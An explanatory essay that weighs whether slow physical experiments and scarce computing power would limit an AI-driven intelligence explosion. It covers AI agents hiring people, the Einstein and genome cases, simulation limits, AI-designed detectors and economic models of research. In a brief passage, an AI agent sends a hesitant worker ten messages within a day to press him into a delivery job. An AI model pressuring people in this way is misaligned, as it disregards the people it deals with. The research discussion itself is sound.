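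The laboratory trial was in some ways too hard a test of AI-directed human labour. The participants had to decide what to ask, whereas Davidson and Hadshar imagine an AI that watches the work and steps in when something goes wrong. AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. And an AI system with a budget would not normally hire beginners for skilled work when it could hire trained technicians.

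But the supply of trained technicians is limited. If AI can't quickly train newcomers, it will have to compete for existing technicians. The assumption that former office workers could double the manual workforce is therefore less plausible for laboratory work than for unpacking deliveries or pulling cables, which take much less training.

### AI agents that hire people

AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps) already hire people. Software engineer Alex Liteplo and co-founder Patricia Tani launched the marketplace RentAHuman on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. People list their skills and hourly rates, and agents can hire them for jobs such as making deliveries or taking photographs. Semafor reported that within weeks the site had more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons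 in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to bring more beer when it was running low.

RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries, but that figure doesn't show how many jobs people have completed. WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work through the site for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent contacted him, so he began applying for jobs himself. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages within 24 hours.

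This suggests that willing people are easy to find for simple errands, at least in large cities. Making sure that a stranger has done the job properly is harder. A human manager can walk over and look, but an AI agent has to ask for photographs or other evidence. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) examines this problem in RentAHuman's listings. A photograph may be enough for an errand, but to check a weld inside a fusion machine or a sample that someone may have contaminated, the agent would need a second skilled person or an instrument.

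Longer jobs give an AI more chance to manage people. Andon Labs, an AI start-up, leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and handed it to an AI agent called Luna. Blooloop reported that the agent advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone, chose whom to hire, and decided on the products, prices, opening hours and decor. The staff greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The agent had $100,000 to spend and was supposed to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that in the first two weeks it made mistakes with the staff's schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

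Andon Labs also let agents hire a barista for a café. But the shop's two full-time workers have contracts with Andon Labs rather than the agent, and the company guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). A company also had to sign the lease. An AI system can choose workers and write their instructions, but a person or company must still take legal responsibility for them.

These cases answer the simplest form of the objection that an AI can't act without a body. They provide little evidence about skilled technical work, because restocking shelves is much easier to explain and check than building a magnet. A better test would be to give an AI agent the budget for a prototype or a laboratory project, let it choose the contractors, and compare the time and cost with those of an experienced human manager.

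### What faster labour does to the ten-month loop

The hypothetical loop from earlier had two months of design, four of labour and four of waiting. If design were instant and AI direction doubled the speed of labour, the loop would take six months instead of ten, a speedup of 1.67 times. If the first two of Davidson and Hadshar's factors went entirely into speed, labour would be six times as fast and the loop would take about 4.7 months, a speedup of 2.1. Even instant labour would raise the speedup only to the 2.5 calculated earlier.

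Davidson and Hadshar's estimate is of throughput, or how much people produce, so a tenfold rise doesn't mean that each project finishes ten times sooner. Suppose ten teams do only the labour, and move on to another project whenever one is waiting. If each project needs four months of a team's time, the teams complete 30 projects a year. With tenfold output they would complete 300, but each project would still take at least four months.

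The extra projects would also need equipment while they wait. If 30 projects start each year and each waits four months, about ten are waiting at any time. At 300 a year, about a hundred would be waiting, and each might occupy a test rig, an incubator or a hospital bed. An AI system can order more rigs and hire people to build them, but until they arrive, equipment replaces labour as the limit.

Extra workers can shorten a single project when they can divide the job, as when several crews work on different parts of a building. Better coordination may help even more where crews spend days waiting for one another or for a missing part. Some of this waiting comes from poor scheduling, which AI direction could fix.

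The ten-month loop leaves out the time needed to get permission. Ethics committees take 50 to 138 days on average, which would lengthen the six-month loop to between 7.6 and 10.5 months, so a slow committee could cancel out everything gained from instant design and double-speed labour. An AI system could prepare a better application and answer the committee's questions the same day, but it can't hire people to approve its own study unless the rules change.

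Waiting time matters more when each turn depends on the one before. With instant design and labour six times faster, the project of five dependent turns would take about 23 months instead of 50, and 20 of those 23 would be spent waiting. Hiring more people would save at most another three months, whereas a design good enough to need only two turns would save 14.

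## The reply that better reasoning needs fewer experiments

Going through the design loop twice instead of five times can save a project more time than adding any number of workers. Some of Kelly's critics think a very intelligent AI would routinely make such cuts, because it would learn more from each experiment and from data people have already collected.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* It accepts that experiments take time and, in line with Amdahl's law, compares research to a shopping trip on which a faster vehicle shortens the ride but not the time spent in the shop. But a shopper who plans well may also need fewer trips, just as better reasoning may reduce the number of experiments needed.

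### How much data a conclusion needs

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly's essay, splits the dispute into two questions: how much data a reasoner needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can run faster than they do now.

On the first, it points out that people have often had everything they needed for an invention without realizing it. The Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, long before anyone built a microscope. These examples have the same weakness as Amodei's use of CRISPR, which is that they include only ideas that turned out to work.

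*Think Twice* also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels. They already knew his face, so the picture only needed enough information to distinguish him from other famous people. It didn't have enough to show someone who had never seen him what he looked like. Similarly, an AI that knows the scientific literature might need very little new data on a familiar problem but much more on an unfamiliar one.

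Good reasoning can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but there is a limit, as a puzzle shows. Suppose one of 1,000 vials is contaminated and each test takes a month. Testing the vials one by one could take 999 tests. A better method is to give each vial a different ten-digit binary number and mix ten pools. The first pool gets a drop from every vial whose first digit is 1, the second from every vial whose second digit is 1, and so on. Testing each pool reveals one digit of the contaminated vial's number, so ten tests are enough, and all ten can run in the same month.

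No reasoner could guarantee an answer with nine yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible sets of results. To manage with so few, it would have to already know something that narrowed the possibilities. If the laboratory's records narrowed them to eight vials, for example, three tests would be enough. Real research is harder, because the right explanation may be one that nobody has thought of.

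On the second question, *Think Twice* suggests making experiments faster and more efficient, running more of them in parallel and choosing better ones. One of its examples is a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once. Such a machine increases the number of tests, but an experiment that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it. *Think Twice* also accepts that physical experiments would still have to confirm a computer model's predictions, so it disagrees with Kelly about how many experiments AI would need and how long they would take.

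### Substitutes for a slow experiment

The supplement lists six ways to avoid or shorten a slow experiment. For each one, the last column of the table gives a case in which it would fail.

| Substitute | How it saves time | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing old data | Earlier observations already contain the answer | Nobody has measured the relevant thing |
| A faster test | A quick result stands in for a slow one | The two results don't agree |
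| Many rough tests in parallel | Random errors average out | Every test has the same fault |
| Combined tests | One experiment answers several questions | Nobody can separate the effects |
| Better instruments | A new device runs experiments faster | Building the device takes longer than it saves |
| A design that works in every likely case | Nobody has to find out which case is true | The cases need incompatible designs |

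Rough tests can work well if their errors are random. Averaging 100 measurements makes the random error ten times smaller, so 100 quick measurements can match one that is ten times as precise. But if a scale reads 5% too heavy, the average of a thousand weighings will also be 5% too heavy.

For the last substitute, the supplement gives the example of GPS satellites, whose designers built the clocks to run with or without Einstein's correction. Allowing for both cost little. But a doctor can't give one patient both a high and a low dose of the same drug at the same time.

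The supplement also compares software with space probes. Programmers release unfinished versions and fix what breaks, whereas probe builders spend years getting a probe right because a failed launch costs so much. This is good evidence that people can reduce trial and error when they have a strong reason to. But engineers also shake probes and put them in vacuum chambers before launch, so success in space partly depends on many tests on the ground.

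### Einstein's use of old data

The supplement's main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in November 1915. In 1919 astronomers tested it during a solar eclipse by measuring how far the Sun's gravity bent starlight. The supplement says this test took eight years to arrive but did not delay any real progress, because the theory already explained the orbit of Mercury.

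The figure of eight years is right only if the count starts in 1911, when Einstein calculated the bending of light from an earlier version of his ideas. *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) explains that the finished theory doubled that prediction. War and bad weather prevented astronomers from measuring the effect before 1915. A successful measurement would have shown that Einstein's best reasoning at the time was wrong by a factor of two.

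The evidence from Mercury was old but plentiful. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, gradually moves round the Sun. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that it moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Ni reports that Le Verrier used 397 observations from Paris and 14 of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun. The crossings went back to 1661, according to *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011).

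Le Verrier had to allow for the pull of the other planets, which moves Mercury's perihelion by about 527 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). After he did, 38 arcseconds per century remained unexplained. Simon Newcomb, with better calculations and more data, corrected that figure to 43 in 1882. Einstein relied on about two centuries of observations of Mercury made by other people, though he needed no new ones.

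Einstein also needed the right equations. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that a draft of the theory explained only 18 of the missing arcseconds (Janssen and Renn 2021, *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*). Einstein kept working on the draft anyway. In November 1915 the final theory gave 43 arcseconds, within the observed range of 45 ± 5. He then listed the 18-arcsecond result among his reasons for abandoning the draft.

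This history gives the reply some support. The observations Einstein needed were already available in 1913, so a better reasoner could have saved two years without any new experiment. But the history also shows why the data mattered. Einstein wrote in 1952 that his equations would be convincing even if none of the three classic tests had worked, yet in 1913 he had trusted a draft that was wrong.

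Physicists could not test some of the theory's other predictions until they had better instruments. Astronomers disagreed for about five decades over whether gravity reddens light from the Sun and stars. According to Ni, Robert Pound and Glen Rebka settled the question with a new laboratory technique. The supplement points out that a civilisation with spacecraft could have tested the theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. But it would first have had to build the spacecraft and the clocks.

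### The Human Genome Project

The supplement gives the Human Genome Project as an example of clever people removing bottlenecks. It says that planners expected to spend 15 years and $3 billion reading the human genome, but that the project finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment.

Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 made the project only 1.15 times as fast as planned, but the pace changed much more during the project. If researchers mapped more than half the genome in the last two years, they worked at least 5.5 times as fast in those years as they did on average over the first eleven.

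Better reasoning probably contributed to this, since somebody had to invent the methods. The new methods made each physical step faster, but researchers still had to read the DNA, because nobody could have worked out its sequence from theory. The work also suited parallel machines, since laboratories could read different stretches at the same time. The project is therefore better evidence that improved instruments speed up research than that better reasoning reduces the need for experiments.

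### Whether new inventions always take decades

*Contra EY*, a 2022 forum post replying to Yudkowsky, argues that a new kind of technology needs a long period of trial and error however intelligent its inventor is. It notes that Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but its engineers could draw on decades of experience with aircraft. The Wright brothers, who had no such experience, needed four years to build a successful prototype, and another 23 years passed before the first mass-produced aircraft. Messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years to get from first synthesis to mass production.

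Based on cases like these, the post predicts that even an AI far more intelligent than people would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of human workers for its supplies.

One commenter objected that the historical gaps include much more than trial and error. Inventors lacked money or suitable materials, or lost interest for years at a time. The dates therefore can't show how long a determined, well-funded effort would take. The P-80 also partly supports the other side, because it shows how quickly people can build something new when they already understand the field. An AI would start with everything people have published about aircraft, vaccines and robots. It would have to experiment most where they have published little.

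### When a simulation can replace a test

An AI could avoid some of this trial and error by testing its designs in simulation. That works if scientists know the equations that govern the system, have enough computing power to solve them and have measured the inputs. Designing a large bridge usually meets all three conditions, and *Think Twice* uses it as an example of engineering that has become routine calculation.

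Materials often fail the second condition. The band gap of a crystal is a range of energies that its electrons can't have, and it determines, for example, the colour of an LED. Physicists know the equation they would need to solve to predict it. But on a grid with just ten points in each direction, every electron has 1,000 possible positions. Describing 28 electrons together would then take 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

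Physicists therefore use approximations. A fast one, LDA, often gives a band gap that is wrong by a factor of two or more. Another, GW, is much more accurate but is still off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. GW is also slow for large systems. Ten times as many electrons take about 10,000 times as long, so a calculation that takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons would take nearly two years for 1,000.

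AI may well find better approximations. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures by learning patterns from known ones, without solving the equations for every electron. A commenter on *Contra EY* suggested that an AI could also choose designs that are easy to predict. An AI designing a protein for a certain job could ignore the many candidates whose behaviour it couldn't calculate, even if that meant choosing one that was larger or more complicated than necessary. Engineers do something similar when they use standard parts.

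The third condition is about measurement, where better reasoning helps less. An accurate calculation for pure silicon doesn't give the band gap of a particular block unless someone has measured the block's impurities, temperature and pressure. An AI could infer a lot about a stranger from a week of conversation, but it would still have to ask for the name of their first cat, because some facts leave hardly any trace in other data.

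A simulation that is too inaccurate to replace a test can still reduce the number of tests. Researchers often discard most candidates with a calculation that takes little computing, run a more demanding one on the rest, and make only the best few in the laboratory. Winn (2026) reports in *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* that researchers at MIT have added a component to AI models that helps the models propose stable materials, so laboratories waste less time and money screening out unusable ones. Mistakes in choosing candidates matter less because a physical test comes at the end.

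### Gravitational-wave detectors designed by AI

Gravitational-wave detectors show how far design can get ahead of construction. They detect ripples in space-time, such as those produced by colliding black holes. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected these waves, splits a laser beam between two arms four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton, and the change is measurable in the returning light.

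In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program called Urania to search for better detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beamsplitters alone allow more than 100 million arrangements, too many to try separately, so the physicists simulated a large grid of these parts with adjustable settings. Because making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, the program could change the layout by gradually adjusting the settings.

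The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly two months on 1,000 processors. It produced 50 designs that beat an optimised version of LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, in simulation. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was about four times as sensitive on average, which could let it observe nearly 70 times as many collisions. A simpler version lost half of that sensitivity.

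Some early results relied on gaps in the simulation. When the program checked a design at too few frequencies, it found detectors that worked well only at those frequencies. The physicists also discovered that heat would cause far too much noise in some simplified designs, so they changed the limits and ran the search again. They could correct both problems on a computer because they knew what to look for. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists several sources of noise the model still leaves out, including ground vibrations and the mirrors' suspensions. It also notes that some parts would have to match their design to within about 0.1%.

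Nobody has built any of the designs, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity, which suggests testing the main ideas on a tabletop first. Even individual parts can take years to make. Australian National University's *Ultra-precise ANU coatings help power the next generation of gravitational wave detectors* (2026) reports that a team in Australia spent three years developing coatings and applying them to two beamsplitters for a LIGO upgrade. Physicists also spent months working out how one of the designs reduced noise, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

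The lack of a finished detector doesn't prove that physical steps are the only obstacle. LIGO took more than 20 years from the start of construction to its first detection in 2015, so a detector based on a design published in 2023 would hardly be ready by now. Someone also has to choose a design and pay for it. Klimesch and Krenn's *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* presents a new simulator built for faster searches, which could make designs outnumber detectors even further.

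Smaller equipment allows a much quicker test. Krenn's group used similar software to design a tabletop experiment that links the quantum states of photons with no shared past. Krenn at first thought the design must be wrong, but a mathematical analysis confirmed the design. In December 2024 a team in China reported that it had built the experiment and that it worked, according to Quanta Magazine.

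AI can also improve a detector that already exists. *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth* (Tracey and Buchli, 2025) introduced Deep Loop Shaping, which Google DeepMind's engineers worked on with LIGO's scientists. The software learned to steady the detector's mirrors by practising on simulated detectors. GeekWire reported that in a test on the real detector in Louisiana, based on an hour's worth of data, it kept the mirrors 30 to 100 times quieter than the existing controls did. The simulation replaced a lot of practice on the real machine, and the final test needed no new construction.

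### Which experiments prediction has replaced

Protein structure is the clearest success, since biologists can often use AlphaFold's prediction instead of measuring a protein's shape. But AlphaFold learned from structures that people had already measured, so it mostly replaces a kind of experiment they had done many times.

*Contra EY* pointed out that the 2022 version of AlphaFold gave a single stable shape for a protein, although proteins change shape in the body, and that it left out the other molecules they bind to. AlphaFold 3 added many of those molecules in 2024. But knowing how a protein and a drug fit together doesn't reveal what the drug will do in a patient.

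In optics, physicists know the equations well and can solve them with little computation, so a single experiment may be enough to confirm a design. For new materials, prediction mainly shortens the list of candidates, and a laboratory still has to make the material to test whether it works. Simulations of the hot plasma in fusion reactors also replace some experiments, but not all.

Prediction helps least where existing theories disagree about something nobody has observed. One reader of *Think Twice* gave particle colliders as the best current example of research that intelligence can't speed up much. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva has closed until about 2030 for an upgrade that should let it provide roughly seven times as much data (Bortoletto, 2026, *The Large Hadron Collider Is Getting Its Biggest Upgrade Yet*). AI could find things people have missed in the existing data, but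 it can't use that data to study collisions too rare to appear in it.

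## Whether AI must build anything to improve itself

AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers their companies already have. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore think fusion and cancer are the wrong examples to compare with AI research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this case by supposing that AI takes over AI research while the number of chips stays the same. Any acceleration then has to come from the software loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect software to speed up first. A company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years to make and install. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls very fast gains from automated AI research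 "quite plausible". It treats the time needed to develop physical technologies as a separate question, which hardly anyone has studied.

### One turn of the software loop

An AI system doing AI research might go through the loop like this:

1. It thinks of a change to the training method that might let a model learn the same things with less computing.
2. It writes the code.
3. It trains two small models, one with the change and one without.
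4. It compares them on text and tasks that neither has seen.
5. If the change also helps at larger sizes, the company uses it in the training run for its next big model, which then joins the research.

AI systems already do most of the second step. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code at Anthropic written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and engineering work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

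AI speeds up overall AI progress much less than it speeds up coding. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and experiments also need computing power. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has modelled why a large rise in code need not bring an equal rise in research. If researchers spend half their time on work they can't speed up, even instant coding can at most double their output.

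The largest training runs can also last three months or more, even though they involve no building. A training run is still easier to shorten than an experiment on living cells. If a new method needs a third as much computing, a company can train an equally capable model in one month instead of three. It can also add chips, but only up to a point, because each update to the model starts from the result of the last. Another way to avoid the delay is to keep improving a model after its main training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

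### The feedback condition

Faster research doesn't automatically lead to an explosion, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reduces the problem to whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, would at least double the algorithms' quality.

Quality here roughly means how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing. If quality doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, and the extra effort produces the next doubling. Progress slows if quality rises by less, because each round of effort then brings a smaller gain than the last.

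Small differences matter a great deal over many rounds. Suppose the first doubling in quality takes six months. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take about 27 months if each doubling takes four fifths as long as the one before, but more than 16 years if each takes a quarter longer.

Economists measure this with the return to research effort, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubled six times while effort doubled five times, the return was 1.2. Any return above 1 meets the feedback condition. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and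 a half.

But companies were also adding chips during the years those estimates cover. Ho and Whitfill considered a case in which computing power accounts for about two thirds of research output and labour for one third. Doubling labour alone then raises output by only 26%, and the return falls to about a third of the original estimate, which is below 1. The same data can therefore support a forecast of either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much of the past progress is attributed to the added chips.

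In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes another way extra chips inflate the estimate. Some methods barely help in a small training run but help a lot in a large one. A company that discovers such a method and then enlarges its training runs will credit the whole gain to the algorithm, although part of it came from the extra computing power. Davidson thinks the distortion is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

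He illustrates the correction with invented numbers, in which a year's gain in efficiency falls from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, or about a quarter fewer doublings. That would cut a return of 1.9 to about 1.4, which still meets the condition, but it would cut a return of 1.2, at the lower end of the range, to 0.9, which doesn't.

Davidson and Houlden used such estimates to make a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They gave about a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. 80,000 Hours explains that better algorithms have allowed the same chips to run more than three times as many AI models each year. Three years of such gains in one year would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million.

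### The objection that experiments need computing power

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that could run short in the software loop, including human labour for tasks that AI can't do, training data, and computing power for training models and running AI researchers. Most of the argument has been about computing power for experiments. Millions of AI researchers could have millions of ideas a day, but if the chips can test only a thousand, the rest have to wait.

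Tom Davidson sets out this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a formula that economists apply to factories:

$$Y = \left(aL^r + (1-a)K^r\right)^{1/r}$$

Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour (human or AI) and K is computing power. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to labour. The exponent r describes how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. At r = 1, either can fully replace the other. When r is below zero, each limits what the other can achieve, and the limit gets stronger as r falls.

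Let a be 0.5, and let L and K both start at 1, so that Y starts at 1 too. If r = −1, the formula becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{L} + \frac{0.5}{K}}$$

As L grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero and Y approaches a ceiling of 2. This is Amdahl's law for a task in which AI can speed up half the work. If r = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5⁻⁵, or 32. The table gives the ceiling for other values of r, and the pace with a thousand times as much labour.

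| r | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| Very close to 0 | 32 | Practically no limit |

If r is between −0.2 and 0, its exact value makes only about a threefold difference at first, even though the ceilings are very far apart. Limited computing power might therefore do little to slow the early part of an intelligence explosion but still stop it later.

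Estimates of r from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI once pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implied −0.4, which would limit AI research to less than six times its present pace. Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher value in AI research:

- The economic studies compare cases in which the ratio of labour to equipment varies by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion might change it by a factor of thousands.
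- They measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Eight AI researchers guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company.
- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Researchers can also improve AI in ways that need few large experiments, such as better software around an existing model.

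A sceptic can answer the third point by saying that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reply to the claim that only large experiments matter. But the number of AI researchers grew over the same period, which may have made up for having fewer large experiments.

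Davidson's best guess for r is between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective computing power for training by 100,000 in under a year.

The ceilings also depend on a, which gets less attention. Setting a to 0.5 assumes labour and computing power matter equally at the start. If companies had more chips than their researchers could use well, and a were therefore 0.8, the ceiling would rise from 2 to 5 for r = −1 and from 32 to 3,125 for r = −0.2.

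### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers and computing power can substitute for each other in AI research. They estimated what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek paid for staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. If companies use far more computing power per researcher when it gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are probably good substitutes.

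Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, equals 1/(1 − r). It is the percentage by which companies increase computing per researcher when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. The simpler calculation gave 2.58, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6. At that value, extra labour could speed up research without limit.

Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by how many experiments it could run on models close to the size of the largest ones. This time they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

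The two results differ because the prices moved in opposite directions. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. In the first, the price of a single calculation fell relative to wages, so companies were shifting their spending towards something that was getting cheaper. In the second, the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies were then spending more on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

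The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. A news report had said that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as for training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed.

A better answer depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, but that such runs may reveal little about the largest models. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly, for example by randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams and comparing their progress. An AI company could run that experiment on its existing chips.

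### New evidence from inside the companies

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published some of the missing information in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

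This supports the view that AI can improve a great deal without ever-larger training runs. But Anthropic had to find the better algorithms by experiment, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies kept buying chips throughout these years, so their record can't show how fast algorithms would improve without new chips.

OpenAI has released figures on how well its models predict code from its own software after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Better algorithms, better data or more computing power could each produce such a change, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which is responsible.

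The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied mainly on a different measurement, METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these figures properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

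Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this a chance below 4% of happening by November 2026. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

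Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their more detailed model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, and a later date when they also required a slower start in May. The results are fairly close, but several of the methods start from the same METR estimate, so they would share any error in it. They also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling mistakes.

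Even a speedup of 1.7 gives some evidence about the formula. With a = 0.5, r = −1 and no new chips, reaching it would take nearly six times as much research labour, and progress could never become more than twice as fast. With r = −0.2, it would take about three times as much labour, and most of the possible speedup would remain. If AI's contribution alone made progress well over twice as fast, that would be strong evidence against the stricter version of the objection.

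### Reed's argument that AI needs practice in the world

All of these measurements concern AI's progress at AI research or at predicting text. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon do AI research by itself, but doubts that it would then quickly become superhuman at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that a system that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its own tests without getting much better at the jobs the tests stand for.

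Reed's argument starts from the uneven abilities of current AI. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to work as a lawyer. Reed thinks this is because models become good at what they practise. Companies give them practice by building simulated tasks with automatic scoring, and he cites one supplier whose engineers each spend about a week building a task to correct a single failure. He sees little evidence that skills learned this way carry over far beyond those tasks.

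For most jobs, Reed continues, AI companies don't have the material for their models to practise on. Programming is an exception because code is text, so the internet contains the work itself. For other jobs, it mostly contains descriptions and advice. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A model might predict every word of a president's biography without learning how to win an election. He adds that learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.

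Simulations could supply examples, but somebody has to know whether the simulation is accurate. Reed points out that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. If such a gap exists in programming, where checking is relatively easy, an AI that designed its own test of political skill could go badly wrong. He also argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information doesn't exist until people act, such as how millions of customers will respond to a new product.

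Finally, Reed considers whether AI could avoid this limit through continual learning, which means learning on the job as people do. An AI might not need to know everything in advance if it had already worked out, inside the data centre, how to learn any job within moments of starting it. Reed doubts that the AI could recognise such a method without testing it on a wide range of real problems.

Reed concludes that broad superintelligence will depend on companies using AI throughout the economy and collecting data in the process. Alternatively, an AI company could recreate parts of the economy, for instance by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras. Either approach would be slow and expensive. Kelly makes a similar point about missing information, but Reed applies it to the AI's own skills.

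### Sample efficiency, simulation and continual learning

The fullest reply is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A model trained on chess is useless at Go, but the method behind AlphaZero can master both. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was meant for text but also works for images and sound. On this view, AI inside a data centre would need to invent a sample-efficient method, one that learns a lot from few examples, rather than learn every job there. AI trained with that method could then learn each job from about as much experience as a person needs, which companies might collect in a few months.

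Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that optimists such as Davidson take human learning as proof that such a method is possible. Human learning is good evidence of that but doesn't show how long the method would take to find. The examples of transfer also have limits. Chess and Go both have exact rules and a clear winner, unlike a negotiation. The Transformer architecture also worked on very different kinds of material, but researchers still trained it on large amounts of each.

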